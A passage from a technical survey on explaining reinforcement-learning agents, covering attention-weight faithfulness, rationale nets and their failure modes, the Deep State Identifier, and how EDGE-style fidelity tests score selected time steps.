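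Later in 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights freely for each document, whereas in a real network one trained layer computes the weights for all documents, and the other layers have learned to work with it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false, since attention offers one explanation, which need not be the only one.

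"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests. The first is to train the same network with all attention weights fixed to be equal. If it predicts equally well, the learned weights were unnecessary, and there is little point in interpreting them. The second is to train the network several times from different random starting values and measure how much the attention weights vary. On the diabetes task, the weights for patients without the disease already varied a lot, so it is less impressive that a search could change them.

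Their third test asks whether the weights carry information that another model can use. They copied the LSTM's weights into a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbors, and trained that network with the weights frozen. Finally, they trained a complete adversary, a second network that had to match the first one's predictions while its attention differed as much as possible. Its loss for each document was

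$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where the first term measures the difference between the two predictions, the second measures the difference between the two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. They also tried the adversary's weights in the simpler network. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

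| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, own learned weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short movie reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
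| Long movie reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter. The adversarial models matched the original predictions with quite different attention weights, but the simple network did poorly with those weights on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two other datasets, both of news texts, on which equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones.

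The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that a network can make the same predictions with different attention, and they advise caution about treating the weights as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. They defend only the claim that the weights are not arbitrary. This is weaker than predictor faithfulness, because a weight can mark a generally useful word without showing how much this network relied on it.

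Their tests would take little compute to run on a return predictor. The first is especially relevant because the attention network in You-Shall-Not-Pass was no more accurate than the other classifiers, so it may not have needed its learned weights.

The test with the simple network is less useful for games than for text, because a game state can reveal everything important that has happened so far, while a single word reveals little about the words before it. In the toy task, weights that single out step 5 would easily pass the test even though they miss both the key and the door, because a network that sees only that step can tell whether the door is open.

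### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has moved from reading attention weights to checking them against experiments. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes this change and credits the 2019 papers with motivating it. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has many attention mechanisms, called heads, that run in parallel. Researchers now often change a head's output and measure the effect.

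Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use experiments to learn which heads to trust. They want to know which parts of a text influenced a language model's answer, and they report that simply averaging the weights over all heads is unreliable. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient. To fit the coefficients, they remove random parts of many texts and measure how the probability of the model's original answer changes. The score of a part $s$ is then

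$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\text{heads } j} \theta_j A_j(s),$$

where $A_j(s)$ is the attention that head $j$ gives to that part, averaged over the words of the answer. New texts need no further removals. AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many removals for every text, at a fraction of the cost. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images, and uses the weights of every head as inputs to a predictor of what removing an image region would do.

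One could do the same for a return predictor with many attention heads by blanking out random time steps. This would not help much if the network computes only one set of attention weights, since there would be no others to choose from. At best, it would improve predictor faithfulness, not agent fidelity.

Two papers from October 2026 reach opposite conclusions about attention in time-series models. *CVTA* (2026) introduces a network that predicts irregularly sampled series. When the researchers set the weights of the three most attended variables to zero, the error rose substantially and consistently, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. This is evidence that the network uses the variables it attends to, but weaker evidence that the weights rank them correctly by importance. Serrano and Smith also found that highly weighted items usually matter more than random ones, yet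 gradients often ranked items better than attention weights did. The weights in *CVTA* also apply to variables, not time steps.

Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, studied a network that forecasts the next 24 hours of electricity demand in Panama. The network applies one attention weight to each coming hour's weather and calendar data. Over 31 days, the forecast placed the peak at exactly the right hour about half the time, with a median error of 0 hours. The hour with the highest weight, which readers might naturally take to explain when demand will peak, was never the right one and had a median error of 5 hours.

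The attention weights had a similar pattern from day to day, and the pattern nearly vanished when Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather data with averages. In three training runs with different random seeds, the median error of the attention peak was 4.5, 6 and 1 hours, while the median error of the forecast peak was 0 each time. The model uses one set of weights for all 24 hours of the forecast, so there was never a strong reason to expect the weights to mark the peak. Still, the experiment shows that weights can be stable and sensitive to the input without supporting the obvious interpretation. For a return predictor, sensible-looking weights that recur across episodes are therefore not enough to establish which time steps decide the return.

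### Using attention to move rewards

Like RUDDER, the methods below move delayed rewards to earlier steps to help an agent learn, but they use attention to choose the steps.

Temporal Value Transport, which Hung and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the agent's own attention over a memory of its past experiences. When the agent retrieves an old experience strongly, the method adds a share of the return the agent now expects to the reward at the time of that experience. For example, if an agent at the door retrieves the memory of picking up the key, the method adds reward to the time step when it picked up the key. The method depends on the agent retrieving the right moment, so an action that mattered gets no added reward if the agent doesn't retrieve it.

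Johan Ferret and colleagues proposed self-attentional credit assignment in 2019. They trained a transformer on recorded episodes to predict the sign of the reward at each step. They then split each reward among the earlier steps according to the attention weights at the rewarded step, and used the resulting credit to speed up learning in new but related environments.

To deal with the problem of the last step, they also gave the model only a partial view of the state, since a model that sees the full state can often predict the reward from the current step alone. In the toy task, this would mean hiding whether the agent is holding the key, so that the model has to look back to step 2 to predict whether the door will open. The same approach could help any attention-based return predictor, but someone has to decide what to hide, and a recurrent network could still carry the hidden fact forward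 in its memory.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues applied the idea to training language models on human preferences, where a reward model gives a single score to a finished answer. They spread that score over the answer's tokens in proportion to the attention the reward model had already computed, and reported faster and more stable training. As with RUDDER, good final results do not prove that the reward reached the right tokens. Another reason for doubt is that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention averaged over heads can be a poor guide to what influenced a language model.

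Other agents have built-in attention over parts of the image. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) gives a game-playing agent a module that learns which regions of the screen are important. The module's weights help explain the agent's decision at one moment, but they do not rank the moments of a game.

Some papers also use the word "attention" for saliency maps, including one by Beylier and colleagues and *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind EDGE. Guo, Zhang and colleagues made maps with Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method and compared them with where human experts look. The average correlation rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after it. This result concerns what agents respond to on the screen, so it is not evidence about whether attention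 weights find decisive steps.

### Weights in front of a separate predictor

Guo and colleagues had their own objection to both of their self-explaining baselines. They write the attention network and the rationale net in the same form,

$$\hat{y} = g\bigl(\theta(x) \odot x\bigr),$$

where $\theta(x)$ gives each step a weight, $\odot$ multiplies each step's input by its weight, and $g$ is a second network that predicts the return from the result. People read the explanation from $\theta$, but $g$ makes the prediction, and nothing forces $g$ to use the steps in proportion to their weights.

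Suppose the key gets a weight of 0.1 and the door a weight of 0.9, so that $g$ receives $z_2 = 0.1K$ and $z_4 = 0.9D$. If $g$ computes

$$\frac{z_2}{0.1} \times \frac{z_4}{0.9} = K \times D,$$

it has undone the weighting. Erasing either the key or the door now lowers the prediction from 1 to 0, although the weights rank the door nine times as high as the key. Another $g$ could ignore $z_2$ completely and use the door alone, with the same weights and the same perfect predictions.

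The objection holds when a powerful second network follows the weights and can undo them, but standard attention doesn't quite have this form. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's set-up, the recurrent network comes before the weights, and only a simple output layer comes after them. If Guo and colleagues kept this order, there was no powerful second network to undo the weighting. The mismatch between weights and steps arises earlier, because the weights apply to memories that already mix many steps. EDGE, Guo and colleagues' remedy, puts the explainable part at the end of the model. This prevents a second network from undoing the weights, but EDGE also begins with a recurrent network, so a late step can still carry information about an early one.

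If a weight is exactly zero, rather than just small, no later network can recover the input it multiplies. Jain and Wallace considered this kind of hard selection more promising because if the predictor receives only a few inputs, those inputs must be responsible for its output. A rationale net selects its inputs in this way.

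## Rationale nets and predicting the return from selected steps

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) developed the rationale net for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. In one of their examples, a beer review gives the beer's look five stars. A good rationale for this rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", which is short and enough on its own to predict the rating.

### The generator, the predictor and their shared objective

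One network, the generator, reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. For each word it then draws a number $z_t$, which is 1 if it selects the word and 0 if it doesn't. The other network, the predictor, receives only the selected words and predicts the rating $y$. The cost of a selection $z$ for a text $x$ is

$$\mathrm{cost}(z, x, y) = \bigl(\hat{y}(z, x) - y\bigr)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

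The first term is the prediction error. $\lambda_1$ penalizes each selected word, and $\lambda_2$ penalizes each switch between selected and unselected words, which favors phrases over scattered words. The training data has no labels for the right words, so the networks learn only from the ratings and these two penalties.

Both networks train together to lower the expected cost. The predictor can use ordinary gradients. The generator can't, because each selection is all-or-nothing and a tiny change in a probability has no smooth effect on the words the predictor receives. Averaging over every possible selection is also out of the question, since a text of 200 words has $2^{200}$ of them. Lei and colleagues therefore sample a few selections and use the identity

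$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{cost}] = \mathrm{E}\bigl[\mathrm{cost} \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\bigr],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights. Training on these samples makes cheap selections more likely and expensive ones less likely. Many game-playing agents learn from their rewards in the same way.

The gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose the cost is 0.10 when the generator selects a certain item and 0.24 when it doesn't, and the probability of selecting it is 0.5. The true slope of the expected cost is 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14, so the probability should rise. But a sample with the item gives an estimate of 0.10/0.5 = +0.20, and a sample without it gives −0.24/0.5 = −0.48. On average, half of the samples have the wrong sign, although the estimates average to the true slope. Later versions, such as the one in *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and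 colleagues, 2020), still either select an item or leave it out, but compute the gradient from a smooth approximation.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on 1.5 million beer reviews with ratings for several aspects, such as appearance, smell and palate. About 1,000 of the reviews have labels showing which aspect each sentence describes. The table gives the share of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. Each method selected about 13% of the words for appearance and about 7% each for smell and palate.

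| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Recurrent network with attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Rationale net, independent selections | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Rationale net, each selection depends on earlier ones | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The rationale net clearly beat attention on this task, but Lei and colleagues had made the task easier by removing many reviews in which the aspects had similar ratings. In the full data, the average correlation between two aspects is 63.5%, which they expected to confuse the model. Beer reviews also suit the method because a sentence about the smell can usually be understood on its own, unlike a game state.

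### From selected words to ranked time steps

Guo and colleagues applied the method to episodes by replacing the words with time steps and the rating with the return, using Lei and colleagues' published code. The generator's probability for each step is that step's score, and the K highest-scoring steps form the explanation.

This ranking can be coarse. If the generator gives ten steps a probability near 1 and all the others a probability near 0, the order of the last 20 steps in a top-30 list means very little. Chang and colleagues penalize the distance between the share of words selected and a target share, instead of penalizing each selected word. For episodes, one could set the target share to K divided by the number of steps.

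The penalty on switches makes less sense in a game than in a text. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$ in the beer experiments. With that setting, selecting only steps 2 and 4 of the key-and-door episode incurs a penalty of $10\lambda_1$, for two steps and four switches. Selecting steps 2, 3 and 4 incurs only $7\lambda_1$, so the generator would add the irrelevant step between the key and the door. Selecting only the last step of an episode incurs $3\lambda_1$, compared with $5\lambda_1$ for a single step in the middle, because no later step follows to cause a second switch. This favors the final state, which is the most likely to reveal the outcome.

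### The objective drops the key

The next calculation leaves out the price for switches and charges 0.1 for each revealed step. Step 2 shows only whether the agent picks up the key, and step 4 only whether the door opens. If the generator reveals the same steps in every episode and the predictor does as well as it can, the costs are:

| Revealed steps | Squared error | Price of the steps | Total cost |
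|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Key | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Door | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Key and door | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the generator selects no steps, the best prediction is always the average return of 0.4. If it selects the key step, the best prediction is 0.8 when the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. Selecting the door step leaves no error, so the generator selects the door and leaves out the key. Lowering the penalty per selected step would not make it include the key, because with any positive penalty, selecting both steps gives a higher loss than selecting the door alone. The objective therefore leads to explaining away, because it favors the smallest selection that is sufficient to predict the return.

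Hiding the last two steps from both networks would bring the key back, since revealing it is cheaper than revealing nothing.

### Signalling the answer

The generator reads the whole episode, so the steps it selects can depend on whether the door opened. Suppose it reveals step 3, where the agent only walks, in won episodes and reveals nothing in lost ones. The predictor then learns that a visible step 3 means a return of 1 and a blank episode means 0. It makes no errors, and since 40% of episodes are wins, the average penalty for revealing steps is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

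Revealing the door only in won episodes also gives an objective value of 0.04, as does revealing any other single step in those episodes. No selection rule can give a lower value. The objective therefore has five equally good solutions of this kind, one for each step, and three of them reveal a step where the agent's action had no effect.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes the main advantage of rationale nets as a guarantee that unselected inputs contribute nothing to the prediction. This guarantee holds for the predictor alone, but in the signalling example the generator infers the result from the door and passes it to the predictor through its choice of step. Restricting the generator to reading forward in time would not prevent this, because it could still reveal step 5 whenever the door has opened.

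*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this failure degeneration. It gives the example of a generator that selects the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. In a real case from the paper, a review complains of a cloudy beer that "looks pretty gross", and the 2016 design selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice.

The proposed remedy adds a third network, which tries to predict the label from everything the generator left out. The generator pays a penalty unless this network's error exceeds the main predictor's error by a set margin. Adapted to the squared errors of the toy task, with a margin of 0.2, the penalty is

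$$\max(\text{predictor's error} - \text{third network's error} + 0.2,\; 0).$$

Revealing the door in every episode now gives a loss of 0.22, because the third network can still use the key and has an error of only 0.08. Revealing both the key and the door gives a loss of 0.20, with no penalty. Signalling with step 3 gives a loss of 0.24, since the door is still among the unrevealed steps. So the best selection that stays the same in every episode now includes the key.

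This works neatly because each fact appears at only one step. If the states are visible, steps 2 to 5 all show that the agent has the key, and the generator would have to select all four to leave no useful information in the unselected steps.

### Two networks that lock each other in

Training can also get stuck on a poor selection even without signalling. Suppose the generator starts by revealing only the key. The predictor trains on the key and reaches an error of 0.08. If the generator then reveals only the door, the predictor, which has not been trained on the door, may output 0.4, for an error of 0.24. The generator therefore returns to revealing the key, although a predictor trained on the door would have zero error.

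*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this problem interlocking and attributes it to a concave loss. The loss is concave in the selection probabilities if the predictor is always the best one for the current generator. It can therefore have local minima at several corners, where the generator always makes the same choice, and gradient descent can settle in a bad one.

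To provoke the problem, the researchers first trained the predictor for a number of passes on only the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about the beer's appearance. They then trained both networks to predict the rating for aroma or palate. They compared the 2016 design with their own remedy, A2R. In A2R, a second predictor reads the whole text, with each word weighted by the generator's probability for it, as in attention, and the generator learns from this second predictor. A penalty keeps the two predictions close. F1 here measures how well the selected words match the ones people marked.

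| Aspect and passes on the first sentence | 2016 design: accuracy | 2016 design: F1 | A2R: accuracy | A2R: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 82.6% | 61.5% | 84.5% | 69.2% |
| Aroma, 20 | 76.8% | 11.0% | 80.0% | 46.3% |
| Palate, 10 | 77.3% | 5.5% | 82.8% | 45.5% |
| Palate, 20 | 75.6% | 0.6% | 76.7% | 0.6% |

In the last row, the 2016 design selected the first sentence of every test review, even though that sentence describes the palate in only 0.2% of them. It still reached 75.6% accuracy. So the high test accuracy of Guo and colleagues' rationale net is very weak evidence that it selected the right steps.

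The researchers forced this failure, so it doesn't show how often interlocking happens by itself. In ordinary training, A2R raised the F1 for palate from 51.0% to 58.0% and made almost no difference for appearance. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) argues that A2R isn't guaranteed to avoid interlocking. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, make the same criticism of earlier remedies in general. They train the two networks separately and find the generator with a genetic search, which doesn't follow gradients and so has a better chance of escaping a poor local optimum.

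### Correlations in the data and invariant rationales

A rationale net is trained to select the features that best predict the label, even if they are only correlated with it. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with three yes-or-no features. One causes the label, one is an effect of the label, and one is only correlated with the other two. Each predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, so the objective does not favor the cause.

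Chang and colleagues' solution requires data from several environments, such as reviews of different brands. If the causal feature is "yes" in 60% of cases instead of 50%, its accuracy as a predictor doesn't change, but the probability of a positive label when the second feature is "yes" rises from 0.90 to about 0.926. They therefore train two predictors on the selected words and give only one of them the environment as an additional input. Training penalizes the generator if knowing the environment improves the prediction, because the relation between the selected words and the label then differs between environments.

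In one test, they added a comma or a period to movie reviews. The mark matched the label in 90% of the reviews in one training environment and 70% in the other, but in 10% or 30% of the test reviews. The 2016 design selected the added mark in 78.24% of test reviews and classified 72.25% of them correctly. The invariant version never selected it and classified 87.05% correctly. On beer reviews whose ratings were strongly correlated, with 20-word rationales, the invariant version raised F1 from 12.31% to 53.48% for appearance and from 21.60% to 48.00% for palate.

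Guo and colleagues knew of this version but kept the 2016 design for their baseline because the improved training needs information that their problem does not provide. Their recordings of one fixed agent have no environment labels. Someone with access to the game could create environments by recording the agent against different opponents or recording several agents.

Even then, invariance would not solve explaining away. Suppose a second toy agent is worse at opening doors, so its chance of winning with the key is 0.5 instead of 0.8. An open door still means a win every time. The generator would therefore receive a penalty for selecting the key but not for selecting the door. Invariance can remove a shortcut such as episode length, but not a final state that shows the result, because that state predicts the return equally well for every agent.

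### False correlations from the selection itself

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that even data without misleading correlations can lead to a bad rationale. If periods are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the generator happens to select them more often from positive ones, then a selected period predicts a positive review. The predictor learns this, which rewards the generator for selecting still more periods from positive reviews. Liu and colleagues see this as the origin of degeneration.

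In the first experiment, the generator selected a random 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little information about the rating. Part of the gap is probably ordinary memorization, since the first predictor did much worse on new reviews. The experiment still shows that a predictor can make a useless selection look good during training.

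Their remedy adds an attacker, a network that selects parts of each text to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a period as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a period from a negative review. The predictor then trains to give positive and negative equal probability on whatever the attacker selects.

In the toy task, an attacker would reveal step 3 in lost episodes. Step 3 looks the same there as in won episodes, so the predictor can't predict 50/50 for one and a win for the other, and step 3 no longer works as a signal. Revealing step 4 in a lost episode doesn't have this effect, because step 4 shows a closed door there. The attacker thus separates steps that are informative in themselves from steps that only work as a signal, which the original objective couldn't do.

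The attacker succeeded very often against the standard design. With the remedy, it succeeded around 50% of the time, about what guessing would give. F1 improved in all nine cases tested on the beer reviews (three aspects at three selection lengths each). The largest gain was 9.0 points, from 48.8% to 57.8%, and the smallest was 0.9. Liu and colleagues used the same random seed for all the text experiments, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. They did not test return prediction, and the remedy would still allow the generator to select the door and leave out the key.

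### The Deep State Identifier

The closest successor to the rationale net for returns is the Deep State Identifier from *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, which does not need the agent's actions. Its return predictor $G$ trains on complete episodes. A second network, the detector, gives each frame $s_t$ a weight $m_t$ between 0 and 1, and these weights form a soft mask that also serves as the ranking. The detector minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

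$$\ell\bigl(G(m \odot s),\, y\bigr), \qquad \sum_t m_t, \qquad -\,\ell\bigl(G((1-m) \odot s),\, y\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $\odot$ multiplies each frame by its weight. The first loss makes the selected frames sufficient to predict the return, and the second keeps the selection compact. The third, the "reverse loss", makes the remaining frames useless for the prediction.

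The predictor learns from whole episodes, so it cannot learn to treat the choice of steps as a signal, such as a visible step 3 meaning a win. But it then has to predict returns from masked episodes unlike any in its training data. The method relies on the network to generalize to these episodes, but a mask might also score well because the network reacts oddly to blank frames. The weights are also soft, so the objection to weighting before prediction applies here too, because a frame at half brightness still shows where the ball is.

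Whether this method finds the key depends on the predictor. For the perfect predictors $f_c(K, D) = D(K + c(1-K))$ from earlier, a mask that shows only the door of a won episode gives a prediction of $c$ and a squared error of $(1-c)^2$. With a penalty of 0.1 per selected step, adding the key lowers the total loss only if $(1-c)^2$ exceeds 0.1, which means that $c$ is below about 0.68. The reverse loss doesn't help, because these predictors all output 0 already once the door is hidden. The third network in the 2019 remedy, however, trains on the steps that weren't selected, so it can learn to predict the return from the key.

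The researchers tested the three losses in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They labeled the states they considered critical, such as those just before the agent picks up the key or opens a door, and measured how well the detector found them.

| Losses used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 68.98% |
| Sufficiency and compactness | unstable |
| Compactness and reverse loss | 74.42% |
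| Sufficiency and reverse loss | 76.09% |
| All three | 80.28% |

With the sufficiency loss alone, the detector marked every state as critical and still scored 68.98%. The gain of about 11 points over that score is therefore a better measure of success than the final 80.28%. The labels also reflect what people expect to matter, and nobody checked them by changing the agent's actions.

The average weights, however, show that the detector responded to the key itself and not only to the door. States around picking up the key averaged 78.35 out of 100, and states around opening the locked door averaged 87.55. Trying the locked door without the key averaged only 50.81, about the same as ordinary states.

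In Pong, forcing the agent to act at random at the 30 steps ranked highest by the Deep State Identifier lowered its win rate by 77.67 percentage points when the identifier had trained on that agent's episodes, and by 85.90 when it had trained on episodes from several agents. The test follows one by Guo and colleagues, whose paper reports a drop of 65.47 points for EDGE.

The researchers also attacked 30 randomly chosen steps and tested the method on agents it had not been trained on. The table shows how many points the win rate fell.

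| Agent under attack | 30 random steps | Detector trained on one agent | Detector trained on several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent as in training | 54.88 | 77.67 | 85.90 |
| New agent, different random seed | 63.32 | 30.67 | 85.45 |
| New agent, different length of training | 50.23 | 30.57 | 83.72 |
| New agent, different network design | 49.85 | 39.55 | 76.50 |

The original agent already lost 54.88 points when steps were chosen at random, so the method's advantage over random selection is about 23 points with one training agent and 31 with several. EDGE's 65.47 would be only about 11 points better than chance. In Guo and colleagues' test, the four baselines each lowered the win rate by about 20 to 30 points, far less than random steps did here. Either all four baselines picked less important steps than random selection would, or the two groups' tests differed. The second explanation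 seems more likely, and it makes the comparison with EDGE unreliable.

A detector trained on one agent did worse than random selection on every new agent. The critical steps evidently depend on how an agent plays, so a ranking learned from one agent should not be used to explain another. Training on several agents largely solved this problem in Pong.

The last experiment used the critical states to train a better agent for the Atari game Seaquest. A multi-step deep Q-network normally updates its estimates by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. Here it looked ahead to the most critical state within the next five steps instead. This raised the average return from 1,987 to 4,147 with the same amount of training.

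Most of that gain does not require knowing which states are critical. Choosing the number of steps at random between one and five gave an average return of 3,250, which is 58% of the gain. Searching for the best fixed number gave 3,937, and the remaining difference of about 211 points is smaller than the standard deviation of either result.

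## Testing whether the chosen steps mattered

A list of an episode's K most important steps can be wrong even if every earlier stage went well. The return predictor may have relied on other steps, or on these steps even though the agent's actions there made no difference. Guo and colleagues test the list against the predictor by blanking out the rest of the recorded episode, and against the agent by replaying the game. They also measure how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Lower numbers are better in all three tests.

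### Tests on the recorded episode

Let $E$ be a mask that is 1 for the top K steps and 0 for the others, and let $E \odot X$ be the episode with the other steps blanked out. For a win or a loss, the test of predictor faithfulness gives the score

$$-\log F^{c}(E \odot X),$$

where $F^{c}$ is the predicted probability of $c$, the outcome that actually occurred. If the predictor still gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69. For the total reward in CartPole and Pendulum, the score is the change in the prediction, $|F(E \odot X) - F(X)|$.

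Only the second formula compares the predictor with itself. Suppose a predictor gives a lost episode a 95% chance of being a win. A faithful explanation should preserve that mistake, but the first formula would give that explanation a poor score of $-\log 0.05 = 3.0$. Replacing the true outcome with the predicted one would fix this.

A predictor may also predict a win from a completely blank episode, in which case every mask scores well in won episodes. Comparing the mask with K randomly chosen steps would reveal this. Methods are also harder to compare with each other because each has its own predictor. Only the rationale net's predictor was trained on partly blank episodes, so it may do well just because its training included blanks.

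For stability, Guo and colleagues add random noise $\varepsilon$ to the episode and compute

$$\mathrm{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\frac{\lVert S(X) - S(X + \varepsilon) \rVert_2}{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert_2}\right],$$

where $S$ is the list of step scores and the double bars give the length of a vector. The noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the features' largest range. They average over ten draws and leave discrete actions unchanged.

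EDGE gets a perfect stability score of 0 in every game because its global explanation is the same for all episodes. A rule that always picked the first 30 steps would also get a 0. The measure also depends on the units of the importance scores, so dividing them all by 100 makes them appear 100 times as stable without changing the ranking of the steps. A good explanation sometimes has to change a lot between similar episodes, because a tiny shift in the ball's path can decide whether the paddle reaches it.

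Neither test involves the game. If a key-and-door predictor uses only the open door at step 5, keeping only that step preserves its prediction perfectly, even though nothing the agent does at that step affects the return. Cases like this can produce the mismatch that Guo and colleagues found between faithfulness to the predictor and fidelity to the agent.

### Replaying the game with random actions

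The agent fidelity test of Guo and colleagues works as follows:

1. Take the K highest-scoring steps and find their longest unbroken run. Call its length $l$.
2. Restart the game and repeat the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
3. Take random actions for the length of the run.
4. Let the agent finish the game, and record the change $d$ between the new return and the recorded one.

An agent whose policy has memory keeps receiving observations during the random actions, so its memory has no gap. The game produces all the states after the replacement, which avoids the impossible episodes that result from editing a recording.

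The score for an episode of T steps is

$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change in the return. A low score means that a short run had a large effect. In the StateMask experiments, Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign and averaged over 500 episodes, so higher is better in their charts and lower is better in EDGE's.

The score is the logarithm of a ratio, the share of steps replaced divided by the share of the maximum effect. With T = 200 and natural logarithms, a run of 10 steps that has the full effect scores log 0.05 − log 1 = −3.0. A single step with a tenth of the effect scores log 0.005 − log 0.1, which is also −3.0, though someone who wants to know what lost the game probably wouldn't find the two explanations equally good.

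The test can also miss the most important step because it replaces only the longest run of selected steps. Suppose step 50 ranks first, and steps 120 to 122 rank 28th to 30th. If K = 30 and no other run is this long, the test replaces steps 120 to 122 and leaves step 50 unchanged. In the toy episode, the key and door steps are not consecutive, so the test can replace only one of them. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several runs as a future improvement.

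The length of the run also depends on how smooth the scores are. If 30 of 200 steps are picked at random, the longest run usually has two or three steps. A method with smoothly varying scores may instead put all 30 steps in one block. If replacing that block always has the full effect, it scores log 0.15 = −1.9. A run of two random steps with a tenth of the effect gets a better score, −2.3. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a window of fixed length and places it where the average step score is highest. This removes the influence of run length when all methods use the same window. *RICE* also includes randomly chosen steps as a baseline.

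### When the return does not change

If the random actions leave the return unchanged, $d$ is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. In EDGE's version, the episode's score is then plus infinity, and one such episode makes the average infinite. The definitions in the EDGE and StateMask papers include no rule for this case.

It must be common, because many of these games have only two outcomes. A single replay of a Pong point either changes the winner or doesn't, so $|d|/d_{\max}$ is either 1 or 0, and "a tenth of the effect" can only be an average over many replays.

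Computing the average therefore requires choosing a rule, and the choice can decide which method scores better. Suppose method A replaces 10 of 200 steps and changes the outcome in half of the episodes, while method B replaces one step and changes it in a quarter. The table gives their average scores (lower is better).

| Rule for unchanged episodes | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | −3.0 | −5.3 |
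| Add 0.001 to the effect before taking the logarithm | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Add 0.000001 instead | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Average the effect over all episodes first | −2.3 | −3.9 |

Leaving out the unchanged episodes is the worst option because it ignores the three quarters of episodes in which method B's step made no difference. The last rule is the safest, and *RICE* does something similar by using the average reward change as $d$.

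### Why the test needs a control run

Many agents choose their actions partly at random, so the return can change when an agent continues from the middle of a recorded episode, even if none of its actions are replaced. A control run measures this change by starting from the same point and letting the agent follow its own policy throughout.

In the key-and-door example, suppose a random action gets the key, or opens the door, with probability 0.25, and the agent cannot go back for a missed key or door. The recorded return is 1. The table shows the average results of replaying the episode many times, with one step replaced each time.

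| Step replaced | Return after a random action | Return in the control run | Change from the recorded return | Change from the control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (walks) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 (key) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 (walks) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 (door) | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 5 (episode ends) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Replaying from step 1 gives the agent a new chance to miss the key and the door, which accounts for the whole change of 0.6 in the return. Comparing replays with the recorded return therefore makes even the walking at step 1 seem important, and it ranks the key first. Subtracting the control run removes this effect and ranks the door first.

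Without a control, the test therefore favors early steps, because more chance events follow them. A method that always picked step 1 would get a fidelity score of log 0.2 − log 0.6 = −1.1 in this episode, only slightly worse than the −1.3 for the door. Guo and colleagues measure $d$ against the recorded episode, which is sound if both the game and the agent are deterministic, since a control run would then reproduce the recording exactly.

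Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, build the control into their definition. The true criticality of step $t$ is

$$c(t, n) = \mathrm{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathrm{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R],$$

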